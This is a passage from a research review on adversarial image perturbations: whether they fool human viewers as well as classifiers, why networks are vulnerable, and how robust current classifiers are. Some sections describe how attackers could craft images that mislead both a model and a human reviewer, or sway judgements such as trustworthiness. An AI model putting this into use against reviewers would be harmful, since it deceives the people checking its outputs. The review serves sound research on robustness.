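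In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, a study of synthetic speech, Lepori and Firestone (2022) argue more generally for sensitive tests, because people often have perceptual knowledge they cannot report when asked directly. Direct questions can therefore underestimate how much human and machine perception have in common.

### Shared sensitivity or a hidden object?

Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle "higher-order" statistics of natural images. These statistics describe how pixels in different places vary together, as in the grain of fur or the line of a contour. Overall brightness and contrast are lower-order properties.

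The researchers tested whether the effect depended on the type of network by comparing convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual system, with self-attention networks, whose design comes from language processing. Perturbations from both types swayed people's choices, to 51.5% for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, so the similarity between people and machines can't come mainly from networks being built like brains. In Experiment 5, another 396 people compared the two types of perturbation directly, at a budget of 16, and chose the self-attention version as more like the target 60% to 63% of the time. Perturbations from the self-attention networks contained stronger edges and tended to follow the contours of the original photograph.

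Edge strength explains only a small part of people's choices, though, with a correlation of 0.16. Across Experiments 2 to 4, how far an image swayed people correlated at 0.13 to 0.29 with how far it swayed a network not used in the attack. People and networks lean in the same direction on average, but a network's response to a particular image only weakly predicts how people will respond to it.

Brain scans also suggest that the overlap is limited. For *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three volunteers and found that activity in early visual areas largely reflected how similar the perturbed photographs looked to the originals. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that perturbations reveal brain-like patterns in models built on robust networks but not in those built on standard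 ones. Perturbations computed on robust models also change people's answers far more often than those computed on standard models.

Hidden features remain a plausible explanation for some of the extra errors at a budget of 32, with or without a time limit. They do not explain Experiment 4, because covering up parts of an omelette should not make one copy look more like a cat and the other more like a truck. Large perturbations may both hide features and make an image look more like a particular class, and the experiments do not show how much each effect contributes.

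Wichmann and Geirhos accept that these perturbations are more than arbitrary noise to people, but object to calling them adversarial examples for humans. In the brief-display study, people were already making many mistakes, the answers were closely related, and the images were so large that they extended well into peripheral vision, where people see less detail. A machine can be fooled under much easier conditions. With a perturbation budget of 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale (about 2.5 on a 0-to-255 scale), an attacker can make a standard network label a photograph of bananas "crocodile".

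They claim that no such change could do this to a person, call this the "crocodile conjecture", and describe a test that would refute it. Viewers would look directly at the perturbed banana photographs for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile". The paired experiments don't come close to refuting the conjecture, because people could slightly prefer one of two copies of a photograph even if everyone labelled both correctly.

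### What a small bias means for a reviewer

Most reviewers see one image and have to say what it shows. Veerabadran and colleagues also tested this task directly, and people made relatively few errors even with a perturbation budget of 16. A reviewer with time to look can therefore still correct the machine's label in most cases.

The bias could matter for ambiguous pictures, such as a blurred animal that might be a dog or a fox. If the perturbation shifts the reviewer's judgement, it will tend to shift it towards the machine's error, and she is unlikely to notice. People's choices differ by only a few percentage points between otherwise identical images, which suggests that such shifts would be rare.

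Reviewers who work fast are more vulnerable to these perturbations. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* found that people who answer faster make more mistakes on images with altered colour, blur or added noise. A perturbation matters more when mistakes are already common. But the brief-display experiment exaggerates the danger for most kinds of review. Even a single glance lasts about 200 milliseconds, around three times as long as the display did, and no mask follows it. The attack also needed noise strong enough for people to see. An attacker who used it against hurried reviewers might cause a few extra errors per hundred images, but would risk being noticed.

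The answers available may matter as much as the time allowed. The airplane photographs swayed people who had to label them "dog" or "cat", and a reviewer whose form lacks the correct category is in a similar position. Adding an option such as "none of these" would presumably remove most of the influence, because nobody with time to look would mistake the airplane for either animal.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of both studies, drew a more alarming conclusion in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, arguing that the results should make us worry more about AI-made stimuli that manipulate people. He showed his audience two copies of a picture, with a budget of 2, and estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the copy perturbed towards "cat", a split of 60 to 40. The controlled experiment found a split of 52 to 48 at the same budget, so most of the effect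 in the room probably came from chance or from people watching each other.

Veerabadran and colleagues argue more cautiously that an influence too weak to matter for one person could still have a reliable effect across a population. Even that effect seems unlikely to matter much for labels, because almost everyone who sees the perturbed vase will still call it a vase. The researchers also raise the possibility, which they did not test, of perturbing a politician's photograph to make the face look more trustworthy. Such judgements have no obvious right answer, so a small perturbation might change them more easily than it changes a label.

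## Which altered images change what people see?

The perturbations described so far mostly leave a picture's content unchanged. A panda labelled "gibbon" still looks like a panda, so a reviewer can correct the label by looking. Other changes of similar size alter the content. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) shows a picture of a 6 that becomes a 5 when a single pixel changes. A reviewer who receives only the second picture will read it as a 5 and cannot know that it was a 6.

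Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make the distinction precise with a "labelling oracle", written $\mathcal{O}$. It gives every possible image the label that people would give it, or a "garbage class", $\bot$, if people would not see anything on the list of labels. Most research on attacks limits the size of the change from $x$ to $x^*$ and assumes that

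$$\mathcal{O}(x^*) = \mathcal{O}(x)$$

A careful reviewer recovers the original label when this holds, but otherwise she can describe the image accurately and still give it a different label.

### Perturbations guided by robust models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (ANNs are artificial neural networks), found that the assumption fails for many ordinary photographs, and that an attacker can use robust models to find where it fails. They used pictures from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They guided the perturbations with four versions of the same network. One was an ordinary model, and the other three were made robust by adversarial training (training on attacked images) with total Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

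The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards. Participants then had unlimited time to pick one of the nine categories.

At a total budget of 30, untargeted perturbations from the model trained with a budget of 3 led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary model had almost no effect. Someone who could make out nothing and guessed among the nine categories would also miss the original 89% of the time, so the result shows that people no longer saw the original animal, but they may not have recognized anything else in its place.

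When photographs had targeted perturbations, people chose the attacker's category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, within the same limit on how much the image could change, did not work. The perturbations also worked on arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media (55%) and on random static (70%), although the altered static often looked unconvincing.

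Untargeted perturbations had about the same effect at display times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, whereas the effect that Elsayed and colleagues found with ordinary networks mostly vanished when people had more time to look.

Perturbations still had to be about twice as strong to make people err as often as a comparable network. To make the comparison fair, Gaziv and colleagues used a second robust network, trained in the same way from a different random start, so that the attack had to transfer to it as it did to people.

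Robust models probably work as guides because they are trained to ignore faint patterns. To change such a model's answer, an attacker has to alter something more substantial, such as the shape of a muzzle, and people use those features too. *L-WISE* (2024) uses the same kind of perturbation to help people learn to tell categories apart. In its enhanced pictures, some existing features of the category look bolder, and some new ones, which the paper calls "hallucinations", seem to appear.

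This does not mean that robust models classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers disagreed. One might label a picture "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%). The average had to be close to 50%, because every choice matched one of the two classifiers and not the other, so the result shows only that none of the four was closer to people than the others.

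A comparison with 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures is better evidence. Their answers matched an individual person's 67% of the time, while people's answers matched each other's 81% of the time. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a model's answers only near natural photographs, and does not specify where the categories should end further away. An attacker can therefore use a robust model to find changes that people respond to, even if the model classifies many other images differently from people.

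### Is a budget of 30 small?

Gaziv and colleagues call their perturbations "low-norm", meaning that the total change is small. If we spread a budget of 30 evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, each value changes by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{30}{388} \approx 0.08$$

or about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. That is roughly ten times the change in the earlier example of a linear classifier, which had a total size of 3.1. The attacker doesn't have to spread it evenly, either. With the whole budget in a tenth of the values, each of those could change by about 62.

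The paper gives two reasons for calling a budget of 30 small. Two photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection, are typically about 130 apart, so the budget covers less than a quarter of the distance to another picture. People also have little trouble recognising photographs with random noise of this size. But random noise is a poor guide to how a chosen perturbation of the same size affects either people or machines. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22, presumably on the same scale. If 30 is more than enough to replace the subject of some photographs, it is less surprising that people's answers change.

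The size of the budget alone doesn't explain the result, though. Veerabadran and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 per value, which can add up to a total of about 24, and Elsayed and colleagues allowed 32, for a total of up to about 49. Those perturbations came from ordinary networks and shifted people's answers by only a few percentage points. I would call a budget of 30 a large edit to one photograph, though a small distance between two. It leaves enough room to change what a picture shows, but the attacker needs a good network to guide the changes.

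Gaziv and colleagues did not ask whether people noticed that the pictures had been edited. Many people probably would notice if they had time to look, just as viewers often noticed the smaller changes made by M-Attack-V2.

### Turning human faces into monkey faces

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with faces in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020). They altered greyscale pictures of human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look like human ones, and patterned noise to look like a face. Some of their methods blended the picture with the most similar real face out of 250. Another altered it to fool 14 ordinary networks at once. The most unusual method used recordings of 22 neurons in face-selective areas of a monkey's brain. The researchers fitted a network to predict these neurons' responses, then altered each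 picture until the predicted responses matched those to the other kind of face.

People recruited online had at least a second to look at each picture and chose between two answers. Half of the pictures were unaltered. The table gives the best method's success at the largest change tested, about 28 per value on the 0-to-255 scale, and the typical change per value needed to fool people or ordinary networks half the time. (Yuan and colleagues report squared errors; the table takes their square roots.)

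| Alteration | Best success with people | Change needed for people | Change needed for networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 64% | 27 | 1.4 |
| Monkey face to human face | 77% | 23 | 2.1 |
| Noise to human face | 94% | 8 | 73 |

For the first two rows, Yuan and colleagues report a gap between people and networks of more than 100 times in squared error, or 19 and 11 times in distance. Both distances are far larger than the factor of two in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, mainly because Yuan and colleagues tested ordinary networks and the attacker had direct access to them.

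The gap is reversed in the last row. People see faces in noise very easily, and the test was also harder for the networks, which had to rate "human face" above 1,000 other labels, while people chose between only two options. The figure of 8 for people is an extrapolation below the range tested.

The 64% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the perturbation may only have hidden the features that make a face look human and left people to guess, as in the brief-display study. Blurring, noise and similar controls produced the wrong answer at most 14% of the time, so general damage to the picture does not explain the result. Hidden features are a less likely explanation for the 77% and the 94%. The attack on 14 ordinary networks had little effect on people, which fits Gaziv and colleagues' later result.

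Recordings from two monkeys support the same conclusion. With the best methods, the neurons responded to 21% of the altered human faces as they would to monkey faces, and to 91% of the altered noise patterns as they would to human faces. Pictures that had this effect on the neurons also tended to fool people. The recordings don't help with monkey faces altered to look human, because simply degrading those pictures often had the same effect.

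Blending a real face into noise was the crudest way to make people see a face there, and it worked best. It seems odd to say that this fooled them, because the face they reported was in the picture.

### When the picture changes and the machine's label doesn't

A robust model can also fail in the opposite direction, by ignoring a change that matters. Tramèr and colleagues call the result an invariance adversarial example. Given an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, it is an altered image $x^*$ such that

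$$f(x^*) = f(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x), \quad \mathcal{O}(x^*) \neq \bot, \quad \|x^*-x\| \leq \epsilon$$

People now see the image as something else on the list of labels, the machine's answer stays the same, and the change is within the allowed limit.

Researchers altered handwritten digits so that people would read them as different digits. For each digit, a program looked for the most similar digit of another kind, allowing small shifts and rotations. To change as few pixels as possible, one version of the attack then copied over only some clusters of the differing pixels. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label.

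The few-pixel attack succeeded on 55% of digits, changing about 26 pixels in those cases. Papernot and colleagues' earlier attack changed 32 pixels on average but left most digits readable, so the number of pixels is a poor guide to what people will see. A second version, which could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale, succeeded on 37%. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within that limit, the success rate rose to 88%.

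One tested model came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the standard test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its answer. The proof is correct, but some changes of that size turn one digit into another, and then the model's answer should change. On the automatically altered digits, the model kept the original label 96% of the time, and its answer matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, its answer matched people's 12% of the time. Where the few-pixel attack had changed people's answers, a model with no defences gave the new label 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for the five robust models.

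A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people, because anyone who had the measure could label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies changes so large that little of the picture remains. The attack must change the image by more than a set minimum while the model keeps its correct label, which reverses the usual constraint. On 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures, with a typical change of about 74 per value on the 0-to-255 scale, the attacked model was still 100% accurate and almost completely confident. A second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, was 48.5% accurate.

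That network was probably a poor stand-in for people. In a pilot study, five people recognised 8% of the pictures at this level and answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, though these figures rest on only 12 judgements. They did about as badly with random noise of the same size, so the pictures may have been too noisy to recognise. The second network did much better on the attacked pictures than on pictures with random noise. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, most of these pictures belong to the garbage class, along with the fooling images that look like television static.

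A reviewer who saw one of these pictures would know at once that something was wrong, and could correct the 5 labelled "3". But neither of the two standard warning signals Borji tested, both based on the model's output scores, flagged any of the pictures. A system that sends reviewers only the cases where its model's confidence is low would therefore not send them these pictures.

### Attacks designed to fool both

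An attacker who expects a human check may try to mislead both the reviewer and the machine. *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks* (Schneider and Apruzzese, 2022) gives the example of someone selling a house on an online marketplace. The seller shows the house in flattering light that could never occur there, so that the site's pricing model will overvalue it and buyers will find the price plausible. The model and the buyers then both overvalue the house for much the same reason.

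They also argue that an invisible perturbation can make an attack easier to detect, because a person who checks the machine's output and sees an obvious panda labelled "gibbon" will suspect one. If the picture is a little confusing, she is more likely to think the machine made a mistake, and it would be harder to prove that anyone meant to fool it.

Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from the list. If $E$ is the compression step, $x$ the original picture (a boot, say) and $t$ a target picture (a sandal), the attacker computes

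$$E(x^*) = b\,E(x) + (1-b)\,E(t)$$

and rebuilds a picture from the result. The smaller $b$ is, the more the picture resembles the sandal, and a search finds the smallest $b$ that keeps the change within the budget. In the version they describe in most detail, the original first loses details that the classifier ignores. This cut a classifier's accuracy from above 99% to 21% on handwritten digits and from above 90% to 53% on pictures of clothing. Blending the two pictures directly, pixel by pixel, fooled the classifier more often, but then both are plainly visible in the blend.

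Some results look like slightly altered originals, some like a mixture, such as a dress with a hint of trouser legs, and some like "forged" members of the target class. Schneider and Apruzzese judged the images by eye and did not test them on other people, so the paper shows that these attacks can fool classifiers but not how often they would fool a human reviewer. They returned to the idea in *Dual Adversarial Attacks* (2023).

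### What "correct" means when people's answers change too

Most experiments on attacks treat the original label as correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in a small human study in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used pictures that a standard attack had altered to fool their best robust model, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. They estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the pictures from such an attack. In one example, people no longer agree that a picture of a horse shows a horse. A benchmark that keeps the original labels for these pictures will count people's answers as errors even when they describe what they see.

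The obvious alternative is to use the answer most people give. Tramèr and colleagues did this with their 70% rule, and Reznik and colleagues found that the majority answer among other people correctly predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. This method works less well when people disagree. At a budget of 30, about 40% of the answers to Gaziv and colleagues' targeted pictures did not match the target. In another experiment, they perturbed photographs towards two categories at once, such as frog and bird, hoping that people would split evenly between them, which would make the majority answer close to random.

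The right standard for a reviewer depends on what the picture is for. A moderator deciding whether to publish a picture needs to know what the public will see in it. If a photograph of a dog now looks like a cat to everyone, "cat" is the useful label, and the original hardly matters. But a buyer looking at a photograph of a house wants to know about the house itself, and a doctor looking at a scan wants to know about the patient. The alteration may have removed that information from the picture, and in that case looking harder will not recover it. The reviewer would need the original file, a second photograph or a look at the thing itself, and she is unlikely to ask for any of these unless she notices the alteration.

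## Why do machines fall for changes that people ignore, and how large is the gap now?

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large shift in a classifier's score, but not why the classifier gives weight to such faint patterns when people manage without them. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism. But several explanations have some experimental support, and they are partly compatible.

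### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers use the faint patterns because those patterns help predict the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will pick up anything in the photographs that improves its predictions, whether or not a person could see it.

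Let $f(x)$ measure how strongly some pattern is present in image $x$, and let the label $y$ be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The pattern is a useful feature if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is also robust if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

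The shape of an ear probably meets both conditions. A faint texture might meet only the first, because the attacker can reverse it with a change that nobody notices.

To test whether such non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. They perturbed every training photograph towards a wrong category, chosen by a fixed rule, and relabelled it with that category. If the rule turns cats into dogs, the new training set contains pictures that look like cats but have a faint perturbation towards "dog" and the label "dog". To a person, every label is wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

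The new network scored 43.7%, against 10% for guessing. A network that had learned from the visible animals would have called ordinary cats "dog" and scored close to zero. When the researchers picked the wrong labels at random, so that the visible content predicted almost nothing, the score rose to 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations must therefore contain information about what real photographs of dogs have in common.

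This also helps to explain transfer. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will learn similar faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled set, and the designs that learned most from it were the easiest to fool with perturbations made for the original network. Reversing the patterns doesn't fool a person who doesn't use them. But the theory assumes that people don't use them and doesn't explain why.

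*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the idea of non-robust features to medical images, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that these features can mislead a standard model even on unaltered photographs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the patterns are useful only to networks that learn from labels. They built training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features and trained networks on them without labels, for example by having them fill in hidden parts of a picture or remove noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a share of what it achieved with complete images. In the worst case across four training methods, this share was 79% for the robust features of CIFAR-10 and 31% for the non-robust ones. On a harder collection,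 the figures were 67% and 13%.

I think this is a better argument against calling the patterns "real features" than against the explanation itself. If a shortcut works on new photographs, that is enough to explain why a classifier trained on labels uses it. But the explanation is incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Preetum Nakkiran, constructed perturbations that fool a network but from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs".

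Gorton and Lewis put more weight on how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has internal dimensions, but the features then overlap, which is known as superposition. An attacker can exploit the overlap by changing many features that each disturb the target slightly. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In a real image classifier, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but a network can be vulnerable without it. The two explanations may describe the same process, since *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that adversarially trained models drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features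 to overlap.

### Ordinary errors in many dimensions

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a less mysterious weakness, which is that classifiers make more mistakes than people on grainy pictures. Take a photograph and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. For a linear classifier, the Euclidean distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is

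$$d = -\sigma \, z(\mu)$$

where $z$ is the function from the formula for d′. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, then

$$d = 0.1 \times 2.33 \approx 0.23$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value typically moves the picture a distance of about $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$. The classifier can label 99% of these noisy copies correctly and still mislabel a picture more than 20 times closer to the original. Random noise almost never moves the original straight toward that picture, but an attacker can find it by following the classifier's gradient.

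Real networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on several of them. For most photographs, the nearest error an attack could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. In one example, a network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. A different attack on the same photograph produced another wrong label, "indri" (a lemur), at only 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong label can't be used to predict how close the others are.

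A theorem about random noise extends part of the argument to every classifier. Whatever shape the set of errors has, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma z(\mu)$ of an error. A classifier can push its errors further away only by making far fewer of them. In the example, increasing the guaranteed limit from 0.23 to 0.5 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million.

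The theorem should hold for people too, if their mistakes depend on the picture rather than on lapses of attention. Suppose someone misreads one noisy picture in a million at the same noise level. Half of all the noisy pictures would then lie within 0.48 of one she misreads, a smaller change than turning a single black pixel white. So either people make fewer mistakes than that, or tiny changes to noisy pictures would fool them and no experiment has found those changes. Showing people random noise would not reveal which is true, because it would take millions of trials to see a single mistake.

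### How many images a model accepts as a cat

The third proposal concerns the images a classifier accepts, including those that look like nothing. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a category $c$ as every possible image that the network assigns to it with high confidence, usually above 90%:

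$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image. To sample this set, they started from random static and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread across, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of $D$ perpendicular directions. If there are three directions, each with a variance of 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the variances are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, the ratio is about 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies along one line.

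| Network | Values per image | Dimensions of real photographs in a category | Dimensions of the images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. For a rough illustration, treat the set as a flat slice with $d$ dimensions and no edges, placed at random. The average squared distance from a random image to the slice is

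$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

With $D = 3072$ and $d = 10$, the squared distance is about 510, which gives a distance of 22.6, almost as far as a second random image would be. With $d = 3060$, the squared distance is 2 and the distance is 1.4. Real sets have edges, and Salvatore and colleagues' toy model accounts for them. In that model the squared distance falls less, from about 500 to about 50.

In a test of the idea on 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy (the share of inputs still labelled correctly under attack) had lower-dimensional sets, and random images lay further from those sets. Nearly all the samples looked like static. Some looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the categories with the lowest-dimensional sets.

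Salvatore and colleagues calculated the figure of 10 for people from ordinary photographs, not by testing people. But people also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and under heavy noise, so a fair comparison would need a sample of everything that people accept as a cat, which nobody has. The samples for the networks also started from static, which favours a high count. Even so, the fooling images showed that a standard network accepts a vast number of images that people would reject. The correlation with robustness is harder to interpret, because static must change more before a robust network accepts it, so the resulting samples will naturally look less like static. Low dimensionality might therefore be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

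### Nobody can compute a gradient through a person

All these comparisons give the machine a harder test. An attacker can calculate the most damaging change to a network's input, but has to guess what would mislead a person. People may appear robust partly because the attacks on them are weaker.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tried to reduce this advantage by attacking brain cells. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing that supports object recognition. They computed perturbations on a robust network that stood in for these sites, then showed the monkey the original and perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each. Over six days, they repeatedly adjusted the network to match the recorded responses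 and used it to compute new perturbations for the next day. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the cells grew 2.7 times, just because the network had become a better model of the cells.

To compare cells with the units of a network, they divided the largest change in response by the ordinary variation $\sigma_r$ in responses to different photographs:

$$s(\epsilon) = \frac{\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon} |r(x) - r(x+\delta)|}{\sigma_r}$$

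Perturbations limited to a total Euclidean size of between 1 and 10, on a 0-to-1 scale, changed the responses of a standard network's units by more than ten times their ordinary variation. The monkey's cells were about ten times less sensitive. But the units of two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the cells, even though the attacker had full access to the networks and only an approximate model of the monkey. Better access to the monkey could only have made its cells look more sensitive.

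Perturbations with an average size of 4 made cells respond to their least preferred category as strongly as they normally did to their most preferred one. At a size of 10, the cells fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their most preferred category. People could barely detect the smallest perturbations. In a separate test, 50 people saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. At a size of 1, they were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

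Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that perception is not necessarily fragile just because individual cells are. The brain presumably recognises a dog from the combined activity of many cells, and a perturbation aimed at one recording site may leave the overall pattern intact. They assume that the monkey still saw a dog, though Guo and colleagues did not test what it saw. Guo and colleagues suggest that a later stage may correct the errors, or that recognition may be less robust than it seems. They propose repeating the procedure with people's answers in place of the recordings, using people's mistakes to improve the attack.

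That experiment would be a much stronger test than the attacks on people described so far, which used networks that nobody had fitted to the viewers' own answers. Even with those networks, Gaziv and colleagues could change what people saw at a budget of 30. Nobody yet knows whether an attacker with a good model of human vision could do it at a budget of 3. This matters less for a reviewer today than for the theory, because attackers don't have such a model either.

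### How robust are the best classifiers?

Standard classifiers have no resistance to a determined attacker. Salvatore and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. A standard ImageNet network's accuracy also falls under attack, from 76.52% to 0%.

Adversarial training has closed much of this gap on CIFAR-10, but slowly. The best robust accuracy at the same per-value budget was 71.07% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. The robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues still described neural networks as "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

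To estimate what further progress would take, Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data. They fitted curves to the results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, however large the network. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about $10^{30}$ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

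The researchers suspected that the test, as well as the networks, contributed to the ceiling on accuracy, so they examined the 2,629 attacked images (out of 10,000) that their best network misclassified. Three team members labelled each image with one of the ten categories and marked their confidence as low or high. They later labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, also labelled the attacked images.

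The three people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images on average, and did about 25% better on the unaltered versions. Their accuracy on the whole test set is 90.46% if we assume they would have correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right. The claim that people also level off near 90% comes from this estimate.

An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their official label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had added features of another animal. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

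| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

People improve in the second column partly because the rule removes images that people got wrong. A larger problem is that the two rows measure different things. The attack searched for images that would fool this particular network, and people were then shown those same images. Bartoldson and colleagues say that their figures do not show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. The judges were also few and knew the collection well.

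The network misclassified 1,902 images (19% of the test set) that still showed their official label well enough to pass the rule. People could therefore have corrected a large share of the errors made by even one of the most robust networks of 2024. For another 7% of the images, nobody who saw only the attacked version could have corrected the error.

### Larger changes in places people ignore

Most image classifiers are built without adversarial training. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked whether these classifiers were becoming more robust anyway as they became more accurate. For 283 networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that would alter each network's answer. More accurate networks took larger changes to fool, with a correlation of 0.70.

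They also compared where the changes fell with maps, collected from people, of the parts of each object that matter for recognising it, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. Here the trend went the other way, with successful perturbations overlapping less with those parts as the networks became more accurate (a correlation of −0.53). For the most accurate network, which classified 89.57% of ordinary photographs correctly, the overlap was slightly negative, so the attack tended to change parts that people consider unimportant.

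Linsley and colleagues describe the larger changes as easier to detect, but they inferred this from the size of the changes and did not show the images to viewers. Size predicts visibility poorly, and people may miss noise in the background. If the trend is real, reviewers would have a somewhat better chance of noticing an attack on a modern classifier, and would still recognise the object. The attack also used only three steps per search. A weak attack needs a bigger change to succeed, so a stronger attack might remove some of the apparent gain in robustness.

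Linsley and colleagues improved both measures with a training method called the neural harmonizer, which rewards a network for relying on the same parts of the picture as people do. Attacks on these networks concentrated on features such as a monkey's face. Fooling a harmonised network took changes about 60% as large as those needed to fool an adversarially trained network of similar design, but the harmonised network was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs. An attack that has to distort the face is more likely to confuse the reviewer too, but it is also easier to notice.

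### Vision-language models at very small budgets

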